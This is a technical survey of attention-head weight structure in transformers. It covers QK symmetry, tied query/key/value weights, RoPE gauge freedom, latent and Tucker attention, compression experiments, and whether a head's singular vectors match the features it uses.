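**Do trained heads look tied?** *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) measures the symmetry of $W_QW_K^\top$ in dozens of pretrained models. Its score compares the squared sizes of the matrix's symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, $-1$ for a skew-symmetric one and about 0 for a large random one. (The printed formula has an extra factor of 2 that doesn't fit this range.) The median over layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. It was 0.15 for GPT-2, 0.12 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.00 for LLaMA3-8B, all of which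 predict the next token.

Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. When token $j$ helps predict token $i$, the gradient adds a multiple of the outer product of $x_i$ and $x_j$ to the QK matrix. If $i$ also helps predict $j$, the gradient adds a multiple of the transposed product, and the sum is nearly symmetric if the two multiples are similar, which the argument assumes. In next-token prediction, only the earlier token of each pair helps predict the later one. Even in BERT-style training, most pairs contribute in one direction at most, because it hides only 15% to 30% of the tokens.

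Using these numbers as evidence about heads has two problems. Saponati and colleagues measured the sum of the QK matrices of all heads in a layer, which no head uses. If one head has the matrix $M$ and another has $M^\top$, their sum is symmetric even if neither matrix is. The LLaMA models also use RoPE, and the measured matrix leaves out its rotations. It therefore gives the scores at distance zero, where a token attends to itself and the skew-symmetric part cancels. Some of RoPE's rotations are slow enough that the matrix still approximates part of the score at short distances, but the 0.00 for LLaMA3-8B isn't comparable to the 0.15 for GPT-2.

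*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) measures the symmetry of each head separately. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads are more symmetric than the average for random weights, and some are almost entirely symmetric. The bias toward symmetry is consistent, but these percentages don't measure how large it is.

Symmetric heads needn't resemble query = key heads either. A negative eigenvalue of the symmetric part means that two tokens with the same sign along some direction lower each other's scores, which a head with $W_Q = W_K$ can't do. Typical heads have plenty of negative eigenvalues. To see why, write a token's self-score as a sum over internal dimensions and use

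$$(x\cdot q_\ell)(x\cdot k_\ell) = \tfrac14\big(x\cdot(q_\ell+k_\ell)\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big(x\cdot(q_\ell-k_\ell)\big)^2.$$

Each head dimension contributes one positive and one negative square to the symmetric part of the query-key form. If the 128 query and key directions of a GPT-2 head are independent, this part has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, and training can only affect their sizes. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* finds that the sizes of the positive and negative eigenvalues are roughly proportional. A score that equals 1 when the eigenvalues are perfectly mirrored around zero has a median of 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the model. Even heads that lean towards symmetry therefore generally attract along some directions and repel along others.

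Some evidence suggests that setting $W_K = W_Q$ works better as a starting point than as a constraint. Saponati and colleagues trained BERT-style models from scratch with the two matrices equal at initialisation but free to diverge afterwards. On Wikipedia, a 4-layer model reached the final loss of its randomly initialised counterpart in 73% fewer epochs, and a 12-layer model did so in 20% fewer. On a smaller dataset of online comments, the 12-layer model gained nothing and ended with a slightly higher loss. The query-key product matrices became less symmetric during training but stayed more symmetric than those in the randomly initialised models.

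**Key = value.** If $W_K = W_V$, the QK and OV tensors share a factor:

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = \sum_{h,\ell}u_h\circ q_{h\ell}\circ k_{h\ell}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{OV} = \sum_{h,\ell}u_h\circ k_{h\ell}\circ w_{h\ell}.$$

When a head uses the same matrix $W_K$ for keys and values, a single change of basis applies to the whole head, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QA$, $W_K$ with $W_KA^{-\top}$ and $W_O$ with $A^\top W_O$. Each of the head's 64 dimensions then links a column of $W_Q$, a column of $W_K$ and a row of $W_O$, whereas in a standard head, query and value dimensions with the same index are unrelated. These 64 triples still depend on the choice of $A$, so they aren't unique.

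The tie reduces the head's capacity. A standard head can find a token by one property and copy another, using up to $2r$ different directions of that token. A tied head has only $r$ directions for both. Latent attention is a looser version of the tie. The keys and values of all heads come from the same $c_K$ dimensions, but each head can use different parts of that space for its keys and its values.

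**Output = value transposed.** With $W_O = W_V^\top$, the OV matrix is $W_VW_V^\top$, again symmetric and positive semidefinite. The head writes along the same directions that it reads. It can copy a feature, but it can't reverse the feature's sign to suppress it or translate it into an unrelated feature. The only remaining freedom to change basis on the value–output side is rotation and reflection, while the freedom on the query–key side doesn't change. In CRATE's derivation, all four matrices coincide, so the QK and OV tensors are the same and a head copies exactly the directions that make tokens attend to each other.

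### Rotary position embedding

With RoPE, the QK matrix of a head depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens: $W_{QK}^h(\Delta) = W_Q^hR_\Delta W_K^{h\top}$, where $R_\Delta$ turns the $j$-th of $r/2$ planes by an angle $\Delta\varphi_j$. In the usual design with $r = 64$, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token and repeats about every 6 tokens, while the slowest repeats about every 47,000. Let $P_j$ be the projection onto plane $j$ and $J_j$ a quarter turn in it. Then

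$$W_{QK}^h(\Delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{r/2}\Big[\cos(\Delta\varphi_j)\,W_Q^hP_jW_K^{h\top} + \sin(\Delta\varphi_j)\,W_Q^hJ_jW_K^{h\top}\Big].$$

Stacking over heads and distances gives a four-way tensor. Its factors in the distance mode are sine and cosine waves that the designer chose and training does not change. Because the waves differ, one can recover the two matrices of each plane from the family, which is why RoPE leaves so little freedom.

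The small freedom that Tran, Bui and colleagues found takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_KB$ changes no score. If the columns of both matrices are independent, then $AR_\Delta B^\top = R_\Delta$ for every distance at which one token attends to another. (Distance zero is awkward, since only the symmetric part matters there.) Take distances 1 and 2, and multiply the second equation by the inverse of the first:

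$$(AR_2B^\top)(AR_1B^\top)^{-1} = AR_1A^{-1} = R_2R_1^{-1} = R_1.$$

So $A$ commutes with $R_1$, and the first equation then gives $AB^\top = I$. Since $R_1$ turns each plane by a different angle, $A$ can't mix planes. Within a plane, scalings and rotations commute with a rotation, but reflections don't, as *FPTQuant* (2025) notes. For example, turning $(1,0)$ by a quarter turn and then flipping the second coordinate gives $(0,-1)$, but flipping first gives $(0,1)$. This leaves one scaling and one angle per plane. Wang and Wang arrive at the same group.

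This depends on the frequencies being distinct. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that if $m$ planes rotate at the same frequency, any invertible complex $m\times m$ matrix can mix them, which gives $2m^2$ real degrees of freedom instead of $2m$. Coordinates that don't rotate can be mixed with each other by any invertible real matrix, as in ordinary attention.

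The surviving quantities have a fairly concrete meaning. For two given tokens, plane $j$ contributes

$$|q_j|\,|k_j|\cos(\Delta\varphi_j + \theta_j)$$

to the score before scaling, where $|q_j|$ and $|k_j|$ are the lengths of the query and key within the plane and $\theta_j$ is an angle that depends on the two tokens. A change of basis can alter each length but not their product, and it can turn the query and key but not change $\theta_j$. The plane therefore has a preferred distance for that pair of tokens, and one can look up which distance it is.

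RoPE also makes a query = key head sensitive to token order, in that swapping two tokens at a fixed offset $\Delta$ can change their score. The head's matrix at that offset is $WR_\Delta W^\top$, and its sine terms are skew-symmetric. The score still can't exceed the larger of the two tokens' self-scores, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

Attention with RoPE and ordinary attention can each represent functions that the other can't. RoPE has fewer redundant parameters, so the set of functions it can represent has more dimensions. Tran, Bui and colleagues argue from this that RoPE can represent strictly more functions, and they offer this as a reason for its popularity. But a RoPE head that rotates all its coordinates can't reproduce an ordinary head that ignores position. Each plane's contribution to the score averages to zero over many distances, so a score that was the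 same at every distance would have to be zero.

When heads share keys as well, all the heads in a group must use the same scaling and angle in each plane. The Llama-style layer with eight groups then has only 512 arbitrary numbers on its query–key side. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates weights to reduce the error from rounding them to fewer bits, skips the query–key rotations in RoPE models because there are too few of them to be useful. It rotates the values and outputs instead, where any $r$-dimensional rotation is still allowed for each group.

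The remaining freedom is small, but it can hide similarities. Suppose that in some plane the second group's keys are always the first group's keys rotated by a quarter turn. Neither set is a real multiple of the other, so a compression method that looks for real multiples misses the similarity. Rotating the plane back in the second group's key matrix, and in the query matrices of all its heads, makes the keys coincide without changing any scores. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) aligns keys this way before compressing them and builds the rotations into the weights in advance.

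### Moving the rotation into the latent space

Ordinary RoPE fits badly with latent attention. The QK matrix becomes $D_QU_Q^hR_\Delta U_K^{h\top}D_K^\top$, and the two up-projections can't be merged into one fixed matrix because the rotation between them changes with distance. DeepSeek's solution, decoupled RoPE, splits each query and key into a part that rotates and a part that doesn't, then adds the two parts' dot products to get the score. This makes the model more complicated to build but arguably easier to interpret, because each head has a content-only QK matrix that is the same at every distance.

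Klein and colleagues propose latent RoPE, which rotates the latent key vector instead:

$$W_{QK}^h(\Delta) = D_QU_Q^hU_K^{h\top}\,R_\Delta\,D_K^\top,$$

where $R_\Delta$ now has size $c_K\times c_K$. (Their equation has the value up-projection in place of $U_K^h$, apparently by mistake.) Rotating by a token's position $m$ and back by another's position $n$ is the same as rotating by $m-n$, wherever in the product it happens. The scores therefore still depend only on relative position. The two up-projections are next to each other again, so one can multiply them in advance, and the model has to rotate each cached vector only once for all heads.

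Latent RoPE also moves the fixed coordinates from the individual heads to the shared latent key space. Under ordinary RoPE, each head has its own meaningful planes, unrelated to those of other heads. Under latent RoPE, each head regains its full $r\times r$ change of basis, but the matrix $L$ that acts on the latent key space must commute with the rotation, which reduces its degrees of freedom from $c_K^2$ to $c_K$. Because all heads now read the same planes, we can meaningfully ask, for example, which heads use the slowest plane of the latent space and what each of them does with it.

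### Factorising the tokens instead of the weights

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, apply a decomposition at a different point. For a token $x$, they arrange the queries of all heads as an $H\times r$ matrix and build it from a few rank-one terms,

$$Q(x) = \frac{1}{R_Q}\sum_{t=1}^{R_Q}a_t(x)\circ b_t(x),$$

where $a_t(x)$ has one number per head, $b_t(x)$ has $r$ numbers, and both are linear functions of the token. Keys and values have the same form, with $R_K$ and $R_V$ terms. The cache stores the factors, which take up $(R_K+R_V)(H+r)$ numbers per token. With 32 heads of dimension 64 and two terms each for keys and values, that is 384, compared with 4,096 for standard attention and 1,024 for the grouped version.

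If the vectors $a_t$ don't depend on the token, this reduces to familiar designs. Multi-query attention has one key term, with $a_1 = (1,\dots,1)$. Grouped-query attention has $n_{KV}$ terms, and each $a_t$ marks the members of one group. Standard attention has $H$ terms with $a_t = u_t$. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe these designs as non-contextual variants of their own.

Once $a_t$ does depend on the token, there is no QK matrix any more. Each query is a product of two linear functions of $x$, so it is quadratic, and so is each key. In the simplest case a head's score has the form

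$$(x\cdot\alpha)(x\cdot\beta)(y\cdot\gamma)(y\cdot\delta)$$

for an attending token $x$ and an attended token $y$. Such a head can respond only when $x$ has both of two features, which a standard head can't do because it adds up the effects of the features separately. On the other hand, $x$ and $-x$ now produce the same query. To describe the scores by a fixed array of weights, one would need two modes for each token and one for the heads, which makes five modes instead of three.

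An analyst could recover ordinary QK matrices by recording the vectors $a_t(x)$ on a particular text and holding them fixed, much as Elhage and colleagues held attention patterns fixed, but these matrices would describe the layer only on that text. The heads are easier to compare, though, because they all build their queries from the same vectors $b_t(x)$. A change of basis $A$ must therefore apply to the whole layer. RoPE rotates these shared vectors, which restricts $A$ to one scaling and one angle per plane, shared by all heads. One can still mix the query terms with each other, and the key terms with each other, so the individual vectors $a_t$ and $b_t$ are not uniquely determined when there is more than one term.

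The table compares the designs for a layer with $d = 2048$, $H = 32$ and $r = 64$. It assumes eight groups for grouped-query attention, 128 latent dimensions on each side for latent attention, Tucker ranks of $(8, 128, 128)$ for Tucker attention, and typical weights throughout. The table includes RoPE only where noted.

| Design | Tucker ranks of the QK tensor | Arbitrary numbers in the query and key weights | Consequence for reading the weights |
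|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | (32, 2048, 2048) | 131,072 | Heads are comparable only through their QK and OV matrices |
| Grouped-query | (32, 2048, 512) | 32,768 | Query matrices are comparable within a group, but CP head loadings there are arbitrary |
| Multi-query | (32, 2048, 64) | 4,096 | The same, with all heads in one group |
| Latent attention | (32, 128, 128) | 163,840 | One small space holds all that heads can read from an earlier token, with arbitrary axes |
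| Tucker attention | (8, 128, 128) | 32,832 | All heads are mixtures of eight matrices, which are themselves arbitrary |
| Query = key | (32, 2048, 2048) | 64,512 | Query lengths have meaning, but scores have no direction |
| Ring of heads | (32, 2048, 2048) | 4,096 | One change of basis serves the whole layer |
| Key = value | (32, 2048, 2048) | 131,072, with none left over for values and outputs | Scoring and copying use the same coordinates |
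| Output = value transposed | (32, 2048, 2048) | 131,072, plus 64,512 for values and outputs | Heads can copy but not suppress or translate |
| Standard with RoPE | (32, 2048, 2048) at each distance | 2,048 | Each frequency plane of a head has meaning |
| Grouped-query with RoPE | (32, 2048, 512) at each distance | 512 | Planes are comparable within a group |
| Latent attention with latent RoPE | (32, 128, 128) at each distance | 147,584 | All heads share the same planes |
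| Tensor product attention | No fixed QK tensor | One change of basis for all heads, plus mixing of terms | Heads share coordinates, but a head has no QK matrix |

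## What spectra and compression experiments show about structure shared by heads

The exact ranks of a trained standard attention layer are nearly always full, so they don't show whether its heads share structure. Researchers have instead measured how quickly singular values fall off in trained models. They have also tested whether models work with fewer terms, either by compressing a trained model or by training a smaller one from the start.

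### Spectra of trained layers

In 2020, Cordonnier and colleagues measured how energy, the sum of squared singular values, is spread across dimensions in the attention weights of BERT-base, which has the same width, head count and head dimension as GPT-2. The QK matrix of a single head was not low-rank on average. They then laid the query matrices of all heads side by side, did the same with the key matrices, and multiplied the two. A third of the dimensions held almost all the energy of this product. They concluded that the heads "learn to focus on the same subspaces".

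The product is weak evidence for that. Multiplying out the blocks gives

$$W_QW_K^\top = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_{QK}^h,$$

which is the sum that Saponati and colleagues also measured, and which no head uses. An unfolding of the QK tensor puts the QK matrices next to each other, while the sum mixes them together. Suppose that 12 heads have nothing in common, but the QK matrices of four of them are ten times as large as the others. Those four heads occupy a third of the dimensions and hold $400/408$ of the energy, or 98%. The sum then looks low-rank although the heads share nothing. Two heads with opposite QK matrices cause the reverse problem, because they share every term and vanish from the sum.

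Multiplying matrices also concentrates energy by itself. In a large square matrix with random entries, the top third of the singular values holds about 74% of the energy. In the product of two such matrices, it holds about 87%. So the product would be more concentrated than its factors even in an untrained layer, and only concentration above 87% needs an explanation.

The finding about single heads has held up better. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, computed the spectrum of every head's QK matrix in GPT-2 and four newer models. The median GPT-2 head needs 49 of its 64 dimensions to capture 90% of the energy, and 20 dimensions capture only 53%. A QK matrix made from random weights of the same shape would need about 51 dimensions to reach 90%, so by this measure training has barely concentrated the spectra of GPT-2's heads.

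The spectra of the newer models are noticeably less flat than those of the others, though Lee calls all five flat. Capturing 90% of the energy still takes more than half of the dimensions (66 of 128 in Mistral-7B and 38 of 64 in LLaMA-3.2-1B), but random weights would take about 109 and 54, so the energy in these models' heads is somewhat concentrated in particular directions. Both models use RoPE, and the measured matrices leave out its rotations.

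To measure what heads share, which the spectra of single heads can't show, Klein and colleagues computed the singular values of the unfoldings in GPT-2 models they had trained. In standard attention, the singular values decay similarly in the query, key, value and output modes. They take this as a sign that a basis much smaller than the model width would be enough for each mode, including the output mode, which grouped-query and latent attention leave at full size.

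The spectrum of the head mode depends more on the architecture. In grouped-query attention, heads share keys, but each head multiplies them by its own queries, so the head mode shows no low-rank structure. The spectrum of latent attention decays much like that of Tucker attention with a head rank of 8, even though nothing in the design of latent attention limits the head rank.

However, the spectrum in the head mode can decay even when the heads share no structure. If the heads' QK matrices are orthogonal to each other as vectors of $d^2$ numbers, the singular values of the head unfolding are the matrices' Frobenius norms, so a layer with a few large heads and many small ones has a decaying spectrum.

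O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, remove this effect by scaling every QK matrix to the same size. They compute the cosine similarity of each pair of heads, collect the results in an $H \times H$ matrix, and divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $v_1, \dots, v_H$. Their effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i v_i \ln v_i\Big),$$

which is $H$ if all heads are perpendicular and 1 if all are identical. In a standard model with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, it is 98.9% of the maximum, or 17.8 heads out of 18. That corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.04 between two heads. In a small model with six heads the figure is 95.4%, which corresponds to about 0.14.

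Repeating the calculation after subtracting the average head lowers the score from 98.9% to 94.0%. A drop is expected because subtracting an average always removes one dimension, so with 18 heads the highest possible score becomes $17/18$, or 94.4%. At 94.0%, the heads are still about as spread out as they can be.

This is evidence against compressing the head mode of a finished layer. Even the best approximation of 12 perpendicular heads of equal size as mixtures of eight matrices would lose a third of the energy. However, this evidence doesn't rule out shared terms. Two heads with 128 equally strong terms each, five of them shared, have a cosine similarity of $5/128$, about the measured value. Heads that share query directions but pair them with different key directions have a similarity of zero.

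Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure the overlap between the 64-dimensional spaces spanned by two heads' weights. They add up the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between the spaces. This sum is 64 for identical spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and changing the basis within a head doesn't affect it. Random spaces of GPT-2's size score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

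The query–query pairing differs most from the random distribution among the 16 ways to pair the four types of weights across GPT-2's heads. Heads with the same known function also tend to overlap. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, a pair of heads from the same functional group has a higher overlap score than another pair about 81% of the time, averaged over groups and weight types.

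GPT-2's heads read from spaces that overlap more than chance would suggest, but the random baseline is easy to exceed. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that even the pairing closest to the baseline has a visibly different spread, and they advise against using the baseline for significance tests. The overlap could also come from the token vectors. If these vary mostly along a few hundred directions, all heads would tend to read from those directions, whatever each head does with the result.

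### Compressing a finished model

Spectra treat all directions as equally important, whereas a compression experiment changes the weights and checks whether the model still works. Cordonnier and colleagues fitted a CP decomposition with a chosen number of terms to the QK tensor of every layer. They then replaced each layer with a collaborative form, in which every head reweights the same set of terms. The original models have 768 terms per layer, except where noted.

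| Model and score | Original | 768 terms | 512 | 384 | 256 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B, ImageNet accuracy | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 80.7 | – |
| BERT-base, average GLUE score | 83.0 | 83.2 | – | 82.5 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| DistilBERT, average GLUE score | 80.0 | – | – | 79.1 | – | – |
| ALBERT, average GLUE score | 85.3 | – | 83.1 | 77.9 | – | – |

DeiT-B, an image classifier, lost one point of accuracy with a third of its terms and no further training after the replacement. This is strong evidence of redundancy in the queries and keys, although the whole model shrank by only 11% because everything else stayed the same size.

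For each task in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Cordonnier and colleagues fine-tuned the language model, decomposed it, and fine-tuned it again. On the three tasks where they tested BERT without the second round of fine-tuning, it kept its performance down to 512 terms and then got worse. The second round could recover the lost performance down to 256 terms. The score of 81.7 at 256 terms therefore comes from a model whose weights changed after the decomposition. It shows that a good model exists near the compressed one, but not that the compressed layers worked as well as the originals before the second round.

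ALBERT's score fell much more with half of its terms, from 73.7 to 49.5 on a task with two possible answers. ALBERT uses one layer repeatedly instead of 12 different layers, and Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that this forces its heads to use more varied projections. The same approximation error might also enter at every pass through the layer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

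A bigger problem is that a decomposition with 256 terms doesn't have to share any of them between heads. Keeping only the 21 strongest directions of each of the 12 heads gives a valid CP decomposition with 252 terms, each used by a single head. A fitted decomposition may do better by merging terms, but the scores in the table don't show by how much. The experiment lacks a control that truncates each head separately to the same total number of terms. If that control scored as well as the fitted decomposition, the experiment would only have shown that heads are larger than they need to be.

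The spectra suggest that truncating each head separately would discard much of its energy, since 20 directions hold only about half of it in a typical GPT-2 head. But they don't show how much a model needs the other half.

Klein and colleagues also convert pretrained models, in this case image classifiers. They use the leading singular vectors of each unfolding as the bases of a Tucker decomposition, then train the converted model on the target dataset. It has almost ten times fewer attention parameters than grouped-query and latent versions of similar accuracy. Cutting the query and key ranks works better than reducing the head rank to 1 or 2. This is consistent with heads reading from common spaces but doing different things there.

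The largest compression figures come from *TensorLLM*, which compresses a layer's attention weights by up to 247 times while the model's accuracy goes up. Its Tucker decomposition of the stacked raw matrices gives all heads the same three bases, one for the model width, one for the internal coordinates and one for the four types of matrix. Each head keeps its own core, so the head mode isn't compressed.

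The method changes one layer at a time and needs no retraining. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, improved from 19.6% to 20.15% on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA with 247-fold compression, and from 51.8% to 68.8% on questions drawn from Wikidata with 47-fold compression. LLaMA 2 improved from 59.3% to 66.75% on judging whether claims are true with 3.5-fold compression.

These numbers don't establish what the layer computes. The 247-fold compression reduces the layer's 67 million attention weights to about 271,000, which is close to deleting its attention, and *TensorLLM* doesn't report the effect of deleting it entirely. The best settings also differ between datasets.

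The losses are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the decomposition faithfully summarizes the layer. On HotpotQA, LLaMA 2's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 18.4% while its loss on the correct answer tripled, from 3.15 to 9.80. A decomposition that preserved the layer's function would have left both figures about the same. The paper attributes the gains on some datasets to compression removing noise left over from training, which may be true, but removing that noise would still change the layer's function.

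The stack also fails the change-of-basis test. Take two heads with $r = 2$ and

$$W_Q^1 = W_K^1 = (e_1\,|\,0.1e_2), \qquad W_Q^2 = W_K^2 = (0.1e_2\,|\,e_1).$$

Both heads have the QK matrix $e_1e_1^\top + 0.01\,e_2e_2^\top$, so they attend identically. If we compress their internal coordinates to a single shared basis vector, we lose half of the energy in the query and key weights, because the strong coordinate is the first in one head and the second in the other. Swapping the two columns of head 2's query and key weights doesn't change what the layer computes, but the same compression then loses only 1%.

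How well the raw stack compresses therefore depends partly on how training happened to arrange the coordinates inside each head. The basis for the model width is less arbitrary. If every head's weights lie exactly in one small subspace of the token space, they stay in it after any change of basis inside the heads. But if the fit is only approximate, rescaling a head's coordinates changes which directions look important.

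A later method, *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), folds the raw attention matrices into tensors with one mode for heads and another for internal coordinates, so it has the same problem. *LatentLLM* (2025) avoids it by compressing queries and keys together to minimise the error in the attention scores. This leads to a Tucker decomposition of an $H \times d \times d$ tensor and produces a model with latent attention. *LatentLLM* is the better starting point for interpreting the factors as well as saving memory.

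### Training with shared factors from the start

Training a factored model from scratch allows a cleaner comparison, because heads that share terms can be given the same number of terms as heads that don't. Cordonnier and colleagues did this for English–German translation and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The standard model has eight heads and 512 terms per layer.

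| Terms per layer | Standard heads | Collaborative heads |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 |

With 64 terms, each standard head has eight of its own, while every collaborative head can use all 64. Sharing recovers 0.54 of the 0.63 points that the standard model lost. A three-layer image classifier shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Cutting its terms to a quarter lowers accuracy from 68.1% to 67.5% when the heads are separate, but only to 68.0% when they share terms.

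This is the best evidence in these experiments that heads can benefit from shared terms. It also shows that much of the compressibility doesn't depend on sharing, since ordinary heads with an eighth of their usual dimension lost only about 0.6 BLEU points.

Klein and colleagues also compressed the value and output side. They trained several versions of GPT-2 from scratch with the same hyperparameters and random seed, both with GPT-2's usual position vectors and with RoPE.

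| Attention | Attention weights | Validation loss | Validation loss with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.6 MB | 2.861 | 2.831 |
| Grouped-query, 4 groups | 37.7 MB | 2.896 | 2.851 |
| Grouped-query, 2 groups | 33.0 MB | 2.869 | 2.872 |
| Latent, 128 dimensions | 26.0 MB | 2.937 | 2.885 |
| Tucker, ranks (8, 128, 128) | 15.7 MB | 2.868 | 2.881 |
| Tucker, ranks (8, 128, 64) | 10.2 MB | 2.917 | 2.908 |
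| Tucker, ranks (8, 64, 64) | 6.3 MB | 2.950 | 2.950 |

Without RoPE, the largest Tucker model almost matches standard attention while using 28% as many attention weights. The difference of 0.007 is too small to be meaningful, because a single run can easily be off by 0.03. The evidence for this is that grouped-query attention did worse with four groups than with two, although four groups can represent everything that two can.

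The gap of 0.05 with RoPE is larger. Part of it could come from latent RoPE, the modified position rotation that Tucker attention requires, rather than from the low ranks. In a smaller test on Shakespeare's works, latent attention did worse with this rotation than with its usual one (3.905 compared with 3.823), but adding latent RoPE improved Tucker attention.

Equal loss also hides some differences. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and is hard to solve without the wider context, perplexity was 16.95 for standard attention and 22.26 for the largest Tucker model, both without RoPE. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

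Most of the compression comes from reducing the query and key ranks rather than the head rank. Limiting the query and key ranks to 128 while keeping a head rank of 12 would cut the query and key weights of a GPT-2 layer from 1,179,648 numbers to 393,360. Reducing the head rank to 8 as well would leave 327,776, a further reduction of only 6% of the original count.

The Shakespeare models test the head mode a little more directly. With query and key ranks of 64, going from eight matrices to six raised the loss from 3.908 to 3.929. Halving those ranks to 32 raised it by another 0.058, to 3.987, but then going from six matrices to four raised it only to 3.989. Heads in these models can evidently be mixtures of a few matrices without much harm. But the dataset is about a megabyte of text, and standard attention itself only reaches 3.855. Attention matters too little on this task for it to be a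 demanding test of how many different heads a model needs.

In the largest experiment, Klein and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters to test whether its 32 heads can share bases of 128 directions in a space of 2,048. The model reached a validation loss of 2.65 with 33.5 million attention parameters, compared with 2.55 for standard attention with 268 million, so the heads can share these bases with a perplexity about 11% higher. (Their table gives the sizes in megabytes, but they match the parameter counts.) The experiment doesn't test compression along the head mode, because all the Tucker versions have a head rank of 32, equal to the number of heads. Each configuration was run only once.

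Similar losses don't show that a factored model works like the original. O'Neill and colleagues found a case where the heads adapt to the constraint. In multi-query attention, all heads use the same keys, and the effective rank of their 2.5-billion-parameter model falls from 98.9% to 86.2%. After subtracting the average head, the effective rank is 91.0%, close to the ceiling of 94.4%. The shared keys give the QK matrices a large common component, and the heads differ through their queries instead, which O'Neill and colleagues call compensation. Studying only the multi-query model would give a misleading picture of how heads in a standard model divide up the work.

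In O'Neill and colleagues' own design, each head's key matrix is a common matrix plus a low-rank correction for that head, and the value matrices have the same form. The model needs 48% of the usual cache and reaches a slightly lower loss than standard attention, 2.376 compared with 2.389. The effective rank of its heads is 98.3%, nearly the same as in the standard model, so sharing a large component of their weights didn't make the heads attend alike. The researchers also note that the common matrix isn't unique, because part of it can be moved into the corrections.

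The same caution applies to Tucker attention. A GPT-2 model trained with a head rank of 8 has eight underlying matrices per layer because the designer chose that number. If the heads of ordinary GPT-2 are as close to perpendicular as those O'Neill and colleagues measured, no Tucker decomposition with a head rank of 8 can approximate them well. Training the factored model would then have produced a different solution of about the same quality, and we could learn little about ordinary GPT-2's heads from its factors.

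### Redundant weights or redundant text

A layer can be compressible even if its heads have nothing in common. Suppose that all token vectors lie in a subspace with $k$ dimensions, and let $P$ be the projection onto it, so that $xP = x$ for every token. Then

$$x\,W_{QK}^h\,y^\top = x\,\big(P\,W_{QK}^h\,P\big)\,y^\top$$

for any tokens $x$ and $y$. Replacing every QK matrix by the one in brackets changes no score in any head, and the query and key ranks of the new tensor are at most $k$. This works for any weights at all, including random ones. The "shared" query and key bases are then just a description of where the tokens are.

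Real token vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, though they aren't confined to a small subspace. To measure how much this matters, Lee ran the five models on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. For each head, he computed the matrix of scores, subtracted each row's average, which doesn't change the softmax output, and took the singular values. Depending on the model, the median head needed 2 to 11 components for 90% of the energy, while its QK matrix needed 38 to 75. In GPT-2, a single component held 72% of the energy.

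Lee concludes that the compressibility is in the data and that fixed projections can't exploit it, because the few relevant directions change with every context. The evidence supports the first claim well, although the newer models' weight spectra are less flat than he suggests. The experiment doesn't establish the second, because it counts the components for each text without checking whether different texts use the same ones.

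Keeping ten components of the scores captures at least 90% of the energy in every model, but in the median case it still moves about 16% to 23% of a token's attention to other tokens. Softmax amplifies errors at the positions that receive the most attention.

*SVD-Attention* (2026) provides evidence against ruling out fixed projections. It scores each singular direction of a head's QK matrix by multiplying the singular value by a measure of how much real tokens vary along that direction, on both the query and the key side. It measures this variation on a small sample of text, then keeps the chosen directions fixed. In RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, this method removed more than half of the average head's rank and lowered F1 on a question-answering benchmark by 0.16 points. The same score predicted where truncation would hurt performance.

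This compression works within single heads and needs no shared terms. A head with a flat spectrum can still be highly compressible because the tokens hardly vary along many of its directions. Even if such a direction has a large singular value, it adds nearly the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax cancels that amount.

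## Whether singular vectors of a head match the features it uses

The singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix splits the unscaled score of an attending token $x$ and an attended token $y$ into $r$ terms:

$$x\,W_{QK}\,y^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)(y\cdot v_k).$$

Choosing perpendicular directions is a convention, but those directions can still match the features the model uses. Several research groups report that the features a head responds to tend to lie close to its singular vectors. If that holds in general, anyone can compute a short list of candidate features for any head in a second.

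### Early evidence from GPT-2

Most of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads in the smallest GPT-2 that do this. Roughly, a duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and a mover head attends to the other name and copies it. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so the mover head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

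In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the channel between the inhibition heads and mover head 9.9. They multiplied an inhibition head's OV matrix by the mover head's QK matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. For whole heads, this score was mostly noise. When they split the OV matrix by SVD and scored each term separately, one term stood out, and in head 8.6 it scored five standard deviations above the average term.

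Merullo and colleagues also tested the term's effect when the model ran. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Deleting the top-scoring term from a single inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7% to 14%. When they kept only one term in each inhibition head, the score fell from 0.7 in the intact model to 0.3 with the top-scoring terms and to 0.04 with the terms that had the largest singular values.

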